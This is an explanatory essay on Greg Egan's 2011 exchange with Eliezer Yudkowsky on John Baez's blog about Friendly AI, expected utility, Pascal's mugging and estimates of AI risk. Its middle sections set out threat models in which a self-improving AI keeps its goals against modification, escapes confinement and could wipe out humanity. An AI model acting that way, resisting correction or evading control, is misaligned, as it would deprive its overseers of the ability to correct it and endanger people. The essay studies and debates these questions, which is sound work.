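# Greg Egan's criticism of Friendly AI on John Baez's blog in 2011, and the replies

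## What did Yudkowsky argue in the interview, and how did Egan come to comment?

In the spring of 2011 the science fiction writer Greg Egan attacked the case for Friendly AI in comments on Azimuth, the blog of the mathematician John Baez. Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for an artificial intelligence whose goals stay good for humanity as it improves itself, and for the research program to design one. Yudkowsky pursued that program at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In March Baez had published a three-part interview in which Yudkowsky argued that work on AI would do far more good than work on the environment, the field Baez was moving into.

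The worry behind Friendly AI goes back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good suggested that there could be an intelligence explosion, in which a machine able to improve itself might quickly become far more capable than humans. Users of LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, call this "foom". Yudkowsky argued that such an explosion would threaten everything people value unless the first self-improving machine was friendly. That would make it an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. The study of such risks was still young in 2011. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, says it emerged as a unified subject in the early 2000s and attributes its unification to a transhumanist outlook, roughly the hope that technology will carry people beyond their biological limits.

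### The three men

Baez was a professor at the University of California, Riverside, who had worked on quantum gravity and on higher category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. His online column, *This Week's Finds*, dates from 1993, and MIRI (2014) noted that it is sometimes called the world's first blog. He had been uneasy about his choice of work for some time. In *Science and the Environment*, Baez (2008) asked whether a mathematical physicist could do anything about the ecological crisis that a biologist or a politician could not do better. In 2010 he moved to Singapore, where a job at the Centre for Quantum Technologies gave him more time to think. Baez (2023) recalled in *Azimuth Project News* that he decided there to do something about climate change and started the Azimuth Project, which was meant to get scientists and mathematicians working on environmental problems.

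After 300 issues of his column on mathematics and physics, Baez (2010) announced in *This Week's Finds in Mathematical Physics (Week 301)* a series of interviews with scientists who held different views of the challenges ahead. Some had changed fields, and he wanted to hear from them because he was trying to do the same. He therefore interviewed Yudkowsky more to seek career advice than to argue with him, and mostly kept his own views out of the interview.

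Yudkowsky told Baez that his long-term goal was for intelligent life of human origin to survive and flourish with its values intact, and that he thought self-improving AI was the best way to achieve this. After failing for some years to interest other people in this, he had gone back to explaining the basics of good reasoning on LessWrong, and he was planning a book on the subject. After the book, he meant to study mathematics for at least a year and then work on the theory of how a system that rewrites itself should make decisions.

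Egan had a mathematics degree too. In Farr's *Piffle interview* (1997), he said that he was born in Perth in 1961, had worked as a programmer, mostly supporting medical research, and had written full-time since 1992. He had co-written a paper on quantum gravity with Baez and Dan Christensen. Users who discussed his comments in XiXiDu's *What To Do* (2011), a LessWrong thread, linked to earlier arguments he had made on the subject, in a blog discussion in April 2008 and in a magazine interview that appeared online in September 2009. One of them had first encountered transhumanist ideas in his novel *Permutation City*. Another pointed out that his latest novel, *Zendegi*, mocks Yudkowsky and LessWrong through fictional stand-ins.

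### The argument of the interview

Baez interviewed Yudkowsky in the autumn of 2010 and published the interview in March 2011 as Weeks 311, 312 and 313 of *This Week's Finds*. By 29 March, the LessWrong user multifoliaterose (2011) had opened a discussion of the last two parts, titled *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)*.

Week 311 begins with Yudkowsky's advice on choosing a field, which was to go where scientists are most confused. In his opinion, that was AI. He said human intelligence had taken people from clubs to spaceships, yet nobody understood it well enough to make a computer do the same. He also saw no reason to think the human mind was the upper limit of intelligence, since neurons are slow compared with what physics allows and evolution is unlikely to have found the best design on its first attempt.

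Suppose, then, that somebody builds a machine that can rewrite itself. Why would its goals survive the rewriting? Yudkowsky answered with a story about Gandhi. Offer Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people, and he will refuse it if he knows what it does, because he judges the pill by the wishes he has now and he does not now want anyone to die. The technical version concerns an agent that maximizes expected utility. Such an agent has a utility function U, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, and it ranks each action a by multiplying the utility of every outcome o by that outcome's probability and adding up the results:

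$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Replacing U with another function is an action, which the agent can rank only by its present U. A future self with different goals would mostly bring about outcomes that score badly on the present U, so the agent keeps its current goals.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that his argument was informal and that he could not formalize it. He told Baez that the existing mathematics of expected utility went into infinite loops when he applied it to an agent modifying the very part of itself that does the modifying. Löb's theorem posed another obstacle. It applies to any proof system at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If □P means "this system can prove P", the theorem says that a system that can prove "□P implies P" can also prove P. A system that could prove its own reliability in general would prove "□P implies P"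 for every P, including false ones, and would therefore prove the false ones too. So a consistent system can never prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true.

This matters for a self-improving machine because it has to decide whether to trust a successor that reasons as it does. Yudkowsky was trying to work out how to build one that would not inspect its own reasoning and conclude that nothing it proved could be trusted. He said a solution would let people build a self-improving AI and know that it would keep whatever utility function it started with. The Gandhi argument applies equally to good and bad goals, so a designer would still have to put the right goals in at the start. Yudkowsky pictured all human minds as a tiny dot in a gigantic space of possible minds. Researchers would have to pick from that space one of the rare minds that people would be glad to have built.

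He then told Baez that anyone who wants to maximize the expected utility of their own contribution should look for a problem where a lot is at stake, the results could vary widely (high variance), a small push might have a large effect and hardly anyone else is at work. He claimed that keeping goals stable in a self-improving AI had no realistic competitor on any three of these criteria, let alone all four.

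Variance does not fit with the other criteria in that list, because an agent that maximizes expected utility cares only about the average of the utilities, not their spread. Yudkowsky probably had in mind a point he makes a little later, when he brings up Richard Hamming, who used to ask his colleagues at Bell Labs what the important problems in their field were and then why they were not working on them. Yudkowsky's explanation was that an important problem does not come with an 80% chance of one more publication within three years, so most researchers discard it without weighing it. On that reading, high variance is a sign of neglect and overlaps with the fourth criterion. The claim that nothing else comes close was an assertion at this stage, since Yudkowsky had not yet compared AI with any other cause.

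Most of Week 312 is about rationality in general, but near the end Baez pointed out that people learn by making mistakes, some of them fatal. He asked how a machine that keeps making itself smarter could learn anything really new without "truly spectacular mistakes". Yudkowsky answered that it could be "conservative externally and deterministic internally".

The external half concerns mistakes about the world. He argued that humans are overconfident because they evolved in competition with one another, and those who stopped to double-check lost out to rivals. A machine need not share this overconfidence. If unsure, it can gather more information or delay acting until it has improved itself further, and its builders need not give it access to heavy machinery until it has matured. If it causes harm by accident, it should revise its picture of the world and keep its goals. He thought such errors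 were recoverable unless a single one could wipe out the planet. He granted that competition between AI companies could still produce a bad situation.

An error in the machine's own code is different, because a machine that accidentally changes its utility function will no longer try to change it back. Over millions or billions of code changes, even a very small error rate would be fatal. Yudkowsky pointed to chip manufacturers, who sometimes prove a design correct before it leaves the factory. Engineers suggest the intermediate steps, one program proves them, and a simpler one checks the proofs. He strongly suspected that a well-designed AI could treat all its own code this way. It could prove that it was still weighing probabilities properly and still pursuing the same goals, though it could prove nothing about the outside world.

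Readers on LessWrong questioned the word "deterministic". In multifoliaterose's thread, one of them found it strange to insist on determinism, since programmers can prove non-deterministic programs correct too, sometimes more easily. Another took Yudkowsky to mean only that the AI must prove each change to its code safe for its goals before making it. That is surely the charitable reading, and a third user had some evidence that the method works on a small scale. Researchers who hunted for bugs in C compilers had found miscompilation errors in every one they tested except CompCert, whose optimizer rests on machine-checked proofs. More seriously, Yudkowsky's answer depends on solving a problem he had called unsolved a week earlier. Unlike a compiler, a self-improving AI has to certify the reasoning of its own successor, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle to doing so.

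In Week 313 Baez finally asked Yudkowsky about environmental work versus AI risk. Yudkowsky considered a large probability of changing the future from one in which 80% of existing species survive the twenty-first century to one in which 95% do. He said even this was "just about impossible to trade off against tiny probabilities" of getting an interesting future instead of one in which intelligent life goes extinct or the wrong sort of AI improves itself.

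This argument also relies on expected utility. Let D be the difference in value between the two species outcomes, and V the difference between a flourishing long-term future and a lost one. If environmental work raises the chance of the better species outcome by p, it is worth pD. If AI work raises the chance of the flourishing future by q, it is worth qV. AI work is therefore worth more whenever V/D is greater than p/q. For example, if p is one half and q is one in a million (both invented numbers), V has to be more than 500,000 times D. Yudkowsky thought the ratio was at least that large, because a lost future would include the loss of every later generation.

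multifoliaterose accepted the principle and doubted the practice. Ordinary events feed into the long-term future as well. Global warming affects human society, and through it the risk of extinction, so environmental work has some small q of its own, and nobody knows how large. The inequality above treats the two causes as separate when they are not.

Baez's reply to Yudkowsky was "Ably argued!"

### From the interview to Egan's comments

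Some readers wanted a fuller answer from Baez. One LessWrong user wrote that Baez had heard an extremely convincing case against spending his effort on environmentalism, had answered with two words and had presumably gone back to his daily pursuits. Baez objected in the thread that the interview had influenced his plans. He invited people to question him under Week 313, and said he was a bit disappointed by how little these issues had been discussed there. On Azimuth, a reader named Eric Jordan politely asked Baez to respond to Yudkowsky, who Jordan said clearly thought environmentalism was a waste of Baez's talents and had argued that millions of bright people were already working on it.

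Baez answered on 24 April 2011 with a post called "What To Do?", in which he explained his decision to stay with the Azimuth Project for the time being. XiXiDu posted extracts and a link on LessWrong. Egan commented in the discussion of Baez's post, and LessWrong users copied out two of his comments. In the first, he dismissed Yudkowsky's way of arguing as "just laughable" and told Baez it was a shame to have given it so much air time. The second was longer and no less harsh. Yudkowsky joined in on Azimuth, and a LessWrong user alerted the others to the "discussion" (the user's quotation marks) between him and Egan.

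This account of what Egan wrote on Azimuth relies on those LessWrong quotations, which were chosen by people who mostly disagreed with him. The user who posted the first comment attributed it to "presumably the real" Greg Egan, and the others discussed his novels without questioning the attribution.

The LessWrong discussions of the interview don't quote any comment by Egan under Weeks 311, 312 or 313, though he may have commented there. His one appearance in the thread on Parts 2 and 3 comes from his answer to a LessWrong user, who had asked various well-known people what they would do with $100,000 that they had to give to charity, and who published his answer with his permission. Egan said he would look for a promising project in tropical medicine and, failing that, give the money to Médecins Sans Frontières. He added that he did not believe there was an "existential threat" from AI.

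## Does the case for Friendly AI rest on tiny probabilities of enormous stakes?

Egan criticized both Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about existential risk, in the first of his two comments. According to the copy that a LessWrong user posted in *What To Do*, he wrote that their strategy was to "contrive probabilities for immensely unlikely scenarios". He said they then adjusted the figures until working on or donating to their own "pet projects" had a higher expected value than anything else. He thought some people found this irresistible because it flattered them with the idea of "saving the universe".

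Set out as an argument, the comment comes to this:

1. Yudkowsky and Bostrom rank causes by expected value.
2. The disasters they want to prevent are immensely unlikely.
3. No evidence settles how unlikely, so whoever does the sum has to pick a figure.
4. With stakes this large, some of the available figures put their own projects first, and those are the figures they pick.

Therefore the ranking gives nobody else a reason to follow it.

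Egan brought in vanity to explain why people fall for a bad argument, not as a premise. There is some tension between his claims that the scenarios are immensely unlikely and that nobody can tell how unlikely they are. He had separate reasons for his low estimate, to do with what minds can and cannot do, but most of his objection depends only on the second claim. His accusation that the two men tuned their numbers is weaker. The copied comment contains no example, and the Week 313 passage contains no number to tune, since Yudkowsky wrote only of "tiny probabilities".

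An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on the guess. A donor has $100,000, which would certainly save 20 lives if given to a clinic. A research group is trying to prevent a disaster that would kill 10 billion people. If the donation has probability p of preventing the disaster, giving it to the research group saves 10 billion times p lives in expectation. That is more than the clinic would save whenever p is above 2 in a billion.

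| Guess for p | Expected lives saved by the research | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 10,000 | Research |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 | Research |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 | Clinic |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.01 | Clinic |

To tell a probability of 1 in 100 million from one of 1 in 10 billion by observation, the donor would need a record of hundreds of millions of similar donations. No such record exists, so the donor's choice depends on a guess. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues more generally that evidence is usually too coarse to give very improbable outcomes a definite probability, and that in some of those cases there are good reasons to round the probability down to zero. If this donor rounded down, they would choose the clinic.

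But the sceptic has to guess as well. If we count future generations, the disaster takes 10 million billion lives, and the break-even point falls to 2 in a million billion. A donor who does the sum and still prefers the clinic must think p is lower than that, and no evidence supports such confidence either. At these stakes nobody has to adjust p to favour the research, because almost any number a person would write down already does. If anything, that makes the method look worse, since the donor can reach the answer while knowing next to nothing about the research.

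### Baez and the long shot

Baez agreed with Egan that multiplying a very large loss or gain by a very small probability is "a highly unstable way to make decisions". XiXiDu copied his remark into the LessWrong thread, presumably from the same discussion on Azimuth. XiXiDu considered Friendly AI the most important cause anyone could support, but partly agreed with Egan, and wrote that there was a limit to what one should do "in the name of mere logical implications".

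Baez had already been arguing with LessWrong users about this before Egan commented. XiXiDu's post *People neglect small probability events* quotes Baez's answer to a question about giving $100,000 to charity, which Egan also answered. Baez granted that a gift to somewhere like the Singularity Institute might be less likely to do good but still be the better bet because it could do so much more good. But he said it would take him a while to find such a place that he trusted, and he hadn't put in the work. He added that "you shouldn't always maximize expected utility if you only live once". He said averages matter when a person makes the same small bet repeatedly, but it may be wise to be risk averse with a large bet that nobody can repeat. He would really have liked to put the money in his retirement account, because the added security might free him to try riskier and potentially very good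 things.

A user in *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)* called his points about risk aversion confused, and cited a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. According to the theorem, anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some function, which decision theorists call the person's utility. The shape of that function already reflects any dislike of risk, so people can be risk averse about money or lives, but not about utility itself.

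Two charities from the page *Tiny probabilities of great value* illustrate this. One saves a single life for certain, and the other has a 1% chance of saving 1,000, which is ten lives on average. Suppose the donor's utility is the square root of the number of lives saved (a function chosen only for illustration). The certain rescue is then worth 1 and the long shot about 0.32, so a donor who maximizes expected utility chooses the certain rescue. If the donor faces the choice 1,000 times and cares about the total, the certain rescues are worth about 32 and the long shots about 99, so the same donor chooses the long shots. The LessWrong user benelliot made the same point, that someone who maximizes expected utility can refuse a bet offered once but take it 1,000 times.

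So the behaviour Baez described can be consistent, though he was wrong to call it a departure from the theory. He agreed that he had put it poorly. He explained that he might choose a high chance of a small good effect, such as teaching mathematics to university students, where somebody else would choose a tiny chance of a very large one, such as working on Friendly AI. Neither of them need be irrational.

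Users commenting on XiXiDu's post pointed out that the square root in the example applies only to the lives this donor saves. If a life counts the same whoever saves it, the curve has to cover everyone alive. With billions of people already on it, 1,000 more lives are worth almost exactly 1,000 times as much as one more, so the long shot is again the better choice. multifoliaterose guessed that Baez might value being certain that his own giving had made some positive difference. People do want that, but the wish is partly about themselves.

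Baez also had a more basic objection to the theorem, which he did not withdraw. He wrote that people make many of their important choices only once, from options they have no time to list and no way to rank, especially when changing careers. The theorem's assumptions fail in such cases. His critic answered that an option Baez had never heard of shouldn't affect his choice between two that he knew, and asked how he could justify picking one option over another if he couldn't rank them. That is a fair question, but people who can't rank their options still have to act, and inventing a probability doesn't give them a ranking they have reason to trust. A year later, *Notes from conversation with John Baez* (2012), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, still records him as rejecting expected utility maximization as the framework for these questions, because the theorem assumes agents with far more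 computing power than real ones have.

Philosophers have since shown that rejecting this multiplication causes problems too. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call a theory reckless if, for any sure payoff and any positive probability, however tiny, it prefers that chance of some large enough prize to the sure payoff. Under a reckless theory that values years of happy life, a person should give up 100 more years for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a vastly longer life, even though they would almost certainly die at once. A theory that isn't reckless must either be timid, passing up arbitrarily large gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or allow that A is better than B and B is better than C without A being better than C. Egan and Baez had good reason to distrust the multiplication, but nobody has found a replacement that avoids odd results.

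### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky had named this problem himself. He recalls in a later essay, *Pascal's Muggle*, that he coined the term "Pascal's mugging" in late 2007. The name alludes to Blaise Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God. In the essay's version, a shabby stranger claims to run our world as a computer simulation and offers to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeroes) for five dollars. The problem is whether you should pay him.

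The obvious reply is that the story is far too unlikely. Yudkowsky's point was that the usual way of assigning such probabilities doesn't make it unlikely enough. On that approach, a hypothesis starts with a probability that halves for every bit of information needed to specify it, so a 20-bit hypothesis starts at about one in a million. But a short description can specify a gigantic number. If Uₖ is the payoff of a hypothesis that takes k bits to write down, its contribution to the expected utility is the corresponding term in

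$$\sum_{k} 2^{-k}\, U_k$$

and when the payoffs grow faster than the probabilities shrink, the terms keep getting bigger and the sum never settles. Every decision then depends on the most far-fetched story anyone can put into words.

He denied that existential risk was an example of this. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, and stakes limited by a number of that size are too small to cause the breakdown. He also regretted the name, because people had begun to use it for any high-stakes appeal, whether or not the probability was low. He argued that Pascal's wager fails because its probability is low, and that high stakes do not make a probability low. GiveWell had used the term in an interview with the Singularity Institute that XiXiDu quotes. The interviewer accepted many of the institute's controversial premises but doubted its team and its approach. Some people had told the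 interviewer that even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify support, but the interviewer rejected that argument as a Pascal's mugging.

Yudkowsky is right on the technical point, but Egan's worry remains, because the ranking becomes unstable long before the sum stops converging. The donor choosing between the clinic and the research group faced stakes nowhere near 10⁸⁰ and still had no way to rank the two options.

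The gibe about saving the universe resembles a mathematical argument from the economist Robin Hanson. He suggested that if the fate of a huge number of people depends on a few, hardly anyone can be among the few, so a hypothesis that puts you there should start with a correspondingly small probability. Yudkowsky applied this to humanity. If the future could hold about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and roughly 100 billion people have lived so far, the starting probability that those people settle its fate is around 10⁻⁶⁸. He thought ordinary experience could overcome this, since it takes only about 226 bits of evidence and a person's eyes send the brain about a million bits a second. But people learn from that experience that they live on Earth at an early date, and they can infer very little from this about whether a particular donation will change anything.

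Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, draws the line differently. Suppose a warlord promises to release medicine that would save millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Snow is very improbable then, but it fits everything we believe about weather, so Kaczmarek would pay pocket change for the chance. But we may ignore a stranger who offers to save a quadrillion people by magic, because believing him would mean throwing out our picture of the world. By this test, a donor may ignore runaway AI only if it doesn't fit the donor's best picture of the world. It fitted Yudkowsky's but not Egan's, so the test doesn't settle their disagreement.

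### Yudkowsky's answer to Egan

In the Azimuth passage that LessWrong users copied, Yudkowsky said he thought the odds of badly done AI wiping people out were "easily larger than 10%". He did not try to defend tiny probabilities. If somebody could make a qualitative argument that the odds were under about 1%, he said, then AI was probably the wrong use of marginal resources, and he would drop it "until everything more realistic has been handled". The resources would then go to other neglected existential risks, such as nanotechnology, rather than to global warming.

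This makes the dispute about the size of a probability rather than about method, and a 10% probability is worrying without any exotic theory of decision. But the concession is limited. When Yudkowsky compares AI with nanotechnology, the same lost future is at stake on both sides and cancels out, so what matters is which work is more likely to avert disaster. When he compares either of them with global warming, the enormous stakes still count. The 1% threshold therefore would not have helped the causes Egan preferred. Yudkowsky would still have ranked nanotechnology above the environment, and on the reasoning of Week 313 a tiny chance of changing the long-run outcome would have been enough.

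Elsewhere Yudkowsky seems to have seen that the Week 313 style of argument was a liability. In a comment under XiXiDu's post, which the replies treat as Yudkowsky's, the commenter recalls telling people at the Singularity Institute never to answer "AI risks are small" with "but a small probability is still worth addressing". That answer sounds like an attempt to shut down debate over the probability, and like the defence of a weak argument. The commenter insisted that existential risks from AI "are not under 5%" and that supporters should say so directly. XiXiDu's post gives a reason to think this matters, quoting an experiment with a coin-tossing game in which the prize doubled with each further toss, up to a maximum that varied between versions. All the versions with maximum prizes above 16 euros and probabilities below 1 in 16 drew the same range of offers. XiXiDu concluded that people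 discount any probability below some threshold, however much is at stake, though Hanson suspected that they were just limiting how many possibilities they considered at once.

A bigger problem with the 10% answer is that it estimates how likely the disaster is, whereas Egan was complaining about estimates of how much good it does to work on the problem or donate to it. The p in the donor's sum is the probability of disaster multiplied by the probability that the donation prevents it, given that it would otherwise happen. If disaster has a 10% chance and the donation has one chance in a billion of preventing it, p is 1 in 10 billion, and the clinic is the better choice. GiveWell's doubts about the team and the approach concerned the donation's chance of helping. Replying to someone who thought the value of a good outcome always outweighs its tiny probability, one user in multifoliaterose's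 thread asked for that value, for the probability, and for how much the probability would rise if the person gave another 10% of their assets.

Yudkowsky at least sketched an answer in his later essay. He argued that anyone alive before an intelligence explosion should expect to have reasonably good opportunities to affect the vast future, and so needn't bother with those that have only a tiny chance of success. He could therefore stand by the Week 313 remark in principle and say that he never had to use it. That is consistent, but it means the case for giving money depends on finding a project with a decent chance of helping, and neither the 10% nor the size of the future can show that a project has one.

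### Where does the 10% come from?

One LessWrong user responded to Yudkowsky's reply with "Finally, some quantification!" The user listed four interpretations of the reply, from the claim that the odds are easily larger than 10% down to the claim that there is a compelling argument for at least 1%, and asked for calculations to support even the weakest. The user also asked for a date, and whether Yudkowsky meant the next 50 years.

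Yudkowsky said on Azimuth that when Baez asked him about timescales, he had answered that he had no logical way of knowing and was reluctant to make something up. He found timescales much harder to guess than whether an intelligence explosion would happen at all. A reader on LessWrong accused him of hypocrisy, since he had once written a post against saying "I don't know". Another defended him, saying the post was about refusing to give any probabilities, and that spreading them widely over many years is a legitimate way to express ignorance. This reader recalled, though unsure of the year, that Yudkowsky put about half his planning effort into scenarios before 2040 and half into later ones. Someone replied that 50% before 2040 didn't sound very spread out.

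He was also reluctant to give exact probabilities on such topics, which he compared to quoting five significant digits for something nobody can calculate that precisely. "Easily larger than 10%" is consistent with that reluctance because it is only a lower bound, but a lower bound also needs an argument. One user offered, with a smiley, to bet against him at 1000 to 1, since nobody would be left to collect if he were right.

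Another user did attempt an estimate, on the assumption that civilization lasts long enough for the question to arise. It had four steps:

1. People build a program that can rewrite itself and that either matches human intelligence or can grow to match it.
2. The program improves itself until nobody can predict its actions in any detail.
3. It can escape from any confinement.
4. It could then wipe out humanity if it "wanted" to.

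The user thought a machine with the wrong instructions would almost certainly try, and could not imagine anyone rationally getting a total below 12%. The user also felt that the chance of people destroying themselves before any of this happens was less than 11 in 12. That leaves at least a 1 in 12 chance of getting that far, and a twelfth of 12% is 1%, the threshold at which Yudkowsky had promised to drop the subject.

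But the user never gave a probability for any single step. The four steps must average about 59% to reach 12%. A reader who gives each step 30%, which is hardly dogmatic, gets 0.8% and should tell Yudkowsky to work on nanotechnology. The list is useful for seeing where people disagree, but you can't tell from it who is right.

Another reader suspected that Egan had failed to see how a small yearly chance of disaster can build up to near certainty, because people will keep trying to build AI and nobody can work around a runaway one. At 1% a year, the chance over a century is 63%. Someone else replied, "If independent." The yearly chances are not independent, because they all depend on the same unknown fact about what machines can do. If Egan was right about that, another hundred years of attempts would not make the disaster any more likely.

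The most sensible comment in the thread came near its end, from a user who found the arguments from vast utilities and small probabilities "both dubious and unnecessary". This user could agree with Yudkowsky that the probability of unfriendly AI was large, and with Egan that claims about the fate of the galaxy were extreme speculation. The user thought the case for Friendly AI needed only the argument that an AI could become capable enough to win a battle with humanity and alien enough to be unfriendly. That argument doesn't depend on the fate of the galaxy, so a donor would have to weigh the clinic's 20 lives only against the lives of people already living. The donor would still have to ask what the money could achieve.

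Yudkowsky's own estimate has risen a long way since 2011. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, reports that Yudkowsky gives misaligned AI a virtually 100% chance of killing everyone, and advises against deferring to him, partly because he had earlier predicted near-term extinction from nanotechnology. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Others have moved towards his view, but not nearly as far. In a 2025 blog post about the book, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalled that around 2008 he had thought such worries comically premature. He was still much less confident of doom than Yudkowsky and Soares, and suspected that they had overlooked practical bottlenecks, but he was now convinced that governments should be more cautious about AI, and he argued for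 this without putting a number on the risk.

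## Who has to prove what, and should an altruist change course?

In his longer comment, Egan assumed that nobody could settle how likely the disaster was. He said that all of Yudkowsky's arguments about the dangers and benefits of AI were "just appeals to intuition of various kinds", as were the arguments against them. Yudkowsky was welcome to live by his own hunches, but Egan saw no reason for anyone else to accept Yudkowsky's "land-grabs" on words like rationality and altruism just because nobody could prove, with mathematical rigour, that his probabilities were wrong. Egan said the world has an almost limitless supply of people who think their ideas are of "Earth-shattering importance" and expect everyone else to follow them or spend a lifetime refuting them. He was relieved that Baez showed no sign of giving up productive work for Friendly AI, or of selling a kidney to pay for other people's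 research on it.

He wrote that he would therefore go back to his day job until he had time to contribute to the Azimuth Project, help refugees again or take up some other "Rare Disease for Cute Kitten" activity. The joke reverses a line from Week 311, where Yudkowsky had said that saving the world through AI research could not compete with a "Society for Treating Rare Diseases in Cute Kittens" unless the audience understood three ideas: scope insensitivity (people care about as much for a few victims as for many), the affect heuristic (they judge things by how those things make them feel) and marginal expected utility (the good that one more dollar or hour can be expected to do). Yudkowsky's point was that people who understood these ideas would see that the more appealing charity was the wrong one.

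Egan's point is that helping refugees is not like helping kittens. A donor can understand all three ideas and still put refugees ahead of AI, because the ideas help with comparing causes but don't provide the probability that AI will kill everyone.

### Intuition and the burden of proof

Egan exaggerated when he said that all of Yudkowsky's arguments were appeals to intuition. In Week 311 Yudkowsky pointed out that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and send signals at no more than 150 metres a second. He concluded that physics allows a mind at least a million times faster than a human one, which would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. Anyone can check that arithmetic, but it concerns hardware, and Yudkowsky said that software was probably a lot more important. The probability depends on whether anybody would write such a mind, how fast it would improve and what it would want,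 and he had only informal arguments about those questions.

By Egan's own account the counter-arguments are intuitions too, so nobody has to accept his low estimate either.

Yudkowsky denied that he was playing "burden-of-proof tennis", in which each side demands a proof from the other and counts the lack of one as a win. (The LessWrong copies don't show whether he wrote this before or after Egan's longer comment.) He offered to drop the subject if someone gave a qualitative argument that the odds were under about 1%, which is much less demanding than the rigour Egan described. But this still requires the critic to argue first. Until someone does so successfully, Yudkowsky keeps his figure of more than 10%, though the copied passage contains no argument for it.

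A court can acquit when the prosecution fails to prove its case, but someone deciding what to do about AI has no such default. Whatever they do, they act as if the danger were large or small, and calling it "not proved" doesn't tell them how likely it is. Yudkowsky was right to that extent. But anyone who asks a stranger to give up a career owes them reasons, and the stranger's failure to refute the argument doesn't count as a reason.

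Egan's complaint fits some of Yudkowsky's readers better than it fits Yudkowsky. After Week 311 appeared, one LessWrong user told Baez that he only had to read the site's main essays and the Singularity Institute's publications to agree that AI mattered much more than climate change. Baez replied that he had read most of them, and had been interested in AI and the possibility of a singularity since about 1980. The user saw only two possible explanations, that there was no strong case or that a world-class mathematician had failed to understand it after 30 years of trying. But someone can understand an argument and give its premises a lower probability. Ignoring that possibility makes agreement the test of understanding, which is roughly what Egan meant by a land-grab.

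### What follows from a crowd of prophets?

Baez had made a gentler version of Egan's point about grand claims in his introduction to the interview. It distressed him that environmentalists, believers in a singularity and others did most of their serious thinking among like-minded people, and so became more confident than an outsider would think reasonable.

Suppose that 1,000 people each claim to have found the most important problem in the world, and that one of them is right. A listener who knows nothing else should give each claim a probability of 0.1%. Suppose also that a true claim has a 50% chance of surviving a week of careful reading, and a false one a 2% chance. About 20 false claims will then survive, so a claim that survives has roughly a 2.4% chance of being the true one. These numbers are invented, but they show why Egan could reasonably ignore most such people without hearing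 them out, and stay doubtful of the few he did hear. They don't show that any particular claim is false, and a 2.4% chance is high if the claim is about human extinction.

People who warn about climate change also say that their problem is of Earth-shattering importance and that everyone should change course, but they can point to measurements. XiXiDu, who partly agreed with Egan in *What To Do*, had a similar distinction in mind and didn't see much of a problem with funding Friendly AI as long as the money didn't come at the expense of work on risks with more empirical evidence behind them.

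### How Baez decided

In his post, Baez wrote that he would happily let everyone else deal with the world's problems, but that this seemed less and less tenable as he studied them, "especially since so many people are doing just that". He thought the Azimuth Project might fail badly but was at least trying something new. Its most visible part was his work on network theory, a step towards the mathematics he thought people would need to understand many kinds of complex systems. He wasn't satisfied, because he found it very hard to work out how best to help the world.

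Baez accepted more of Yudkowsky's point that the environmental field was crowded than his critics noticed. He explained on LessWrong that the interview had helped him decide against "environmentalism" in "the customary sense". He thought it only made sense for him to do something new and different, and that it should involve mathematics because he had spent 40 years getting good at it. One of Yudkowsky's criteria for choosing a problem was that few other people were working on it, and Baez used this criterion to choose what to work on within the cause he already had.

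He would not use it to choose which cause to support. In March 2012 he told GiveWell that he wasn't persuaded by the argument that AI risk deserved more money because it received so little and its consequences might be so large. He expected AI safety to be important in the future but thought climate change and resource shortages were more pressing. He had seen no sign that strong AI was near, and he doubted that the first one would be logic-based like AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. He was right about the design, since today's leading systems are neural networks that learn from large amounts of data.

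In the same conversation he suggested that the most neglected climate research might be in areas that environmentalists disliked as "impure", such as nuclear power, carbon capture and geoengineering. This is less inconsistent than it looks, because neglect makes extra work valuable only if there is something useful for the extra people to do. Baez could describe geoengineering experiments, such as releasing sulphur dioxide into the atmosphere to see how it spreads, but the notes contain no comparable proposal from him for AI.

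His choice is therefore weak evidence about Yudkowsky's argument, because it depended on his skills, his dislike of risk and his doubts about expected utility as well as on how likely he thought a disaster was. It still deserves some weight. He knew the material and, since he was looking for a new direction, had less reason than most people to defend an old one. But if his decision not to work on Friendly AI counts against it, Yudkowsky's devotion to it must count in its favour, which Egan would hardly have accepted.

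### Rationalizing, kidneys and Médecins Sans Frontières

XiXiDu suspected that Baez and others who understood the arguments but disregarded them were rationalizing, because the consequences of agreeing were "unbearable". XiXiDu quoted Robin Hanson, who was on a plane beside his son, with a novel and some music, when he realized how much he needed such things. Hanson wrote that if one of his opinions threatened to take them away, his subconscious would probably make the opposing view seem reasonable. XiXiDu felt the same about Friendly AI, which seemed to leave no room for anything except working on it or earning money for it.

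Another user warned against assuming this too quickly, since people who disagree "may have genuinely different estimates for various probabilities". The user said the assumption could easily lead to a "death spiral", in which a group grows surer of itself by explaining away all disagreement as bias. Baez did have different estimates, as he told GiveWell a year later. A third user pointed out that working on runaway AI makes people look like weirdos, whereas environmental work is normal. The user added that fear for one's children is a powerful motive for denying the danger or, in some people, for dwelling on it. Egan's remark about vanity suggests a motive for believing in the danger, so there are possible motives on both sides, and looking for them cannot show who is right.

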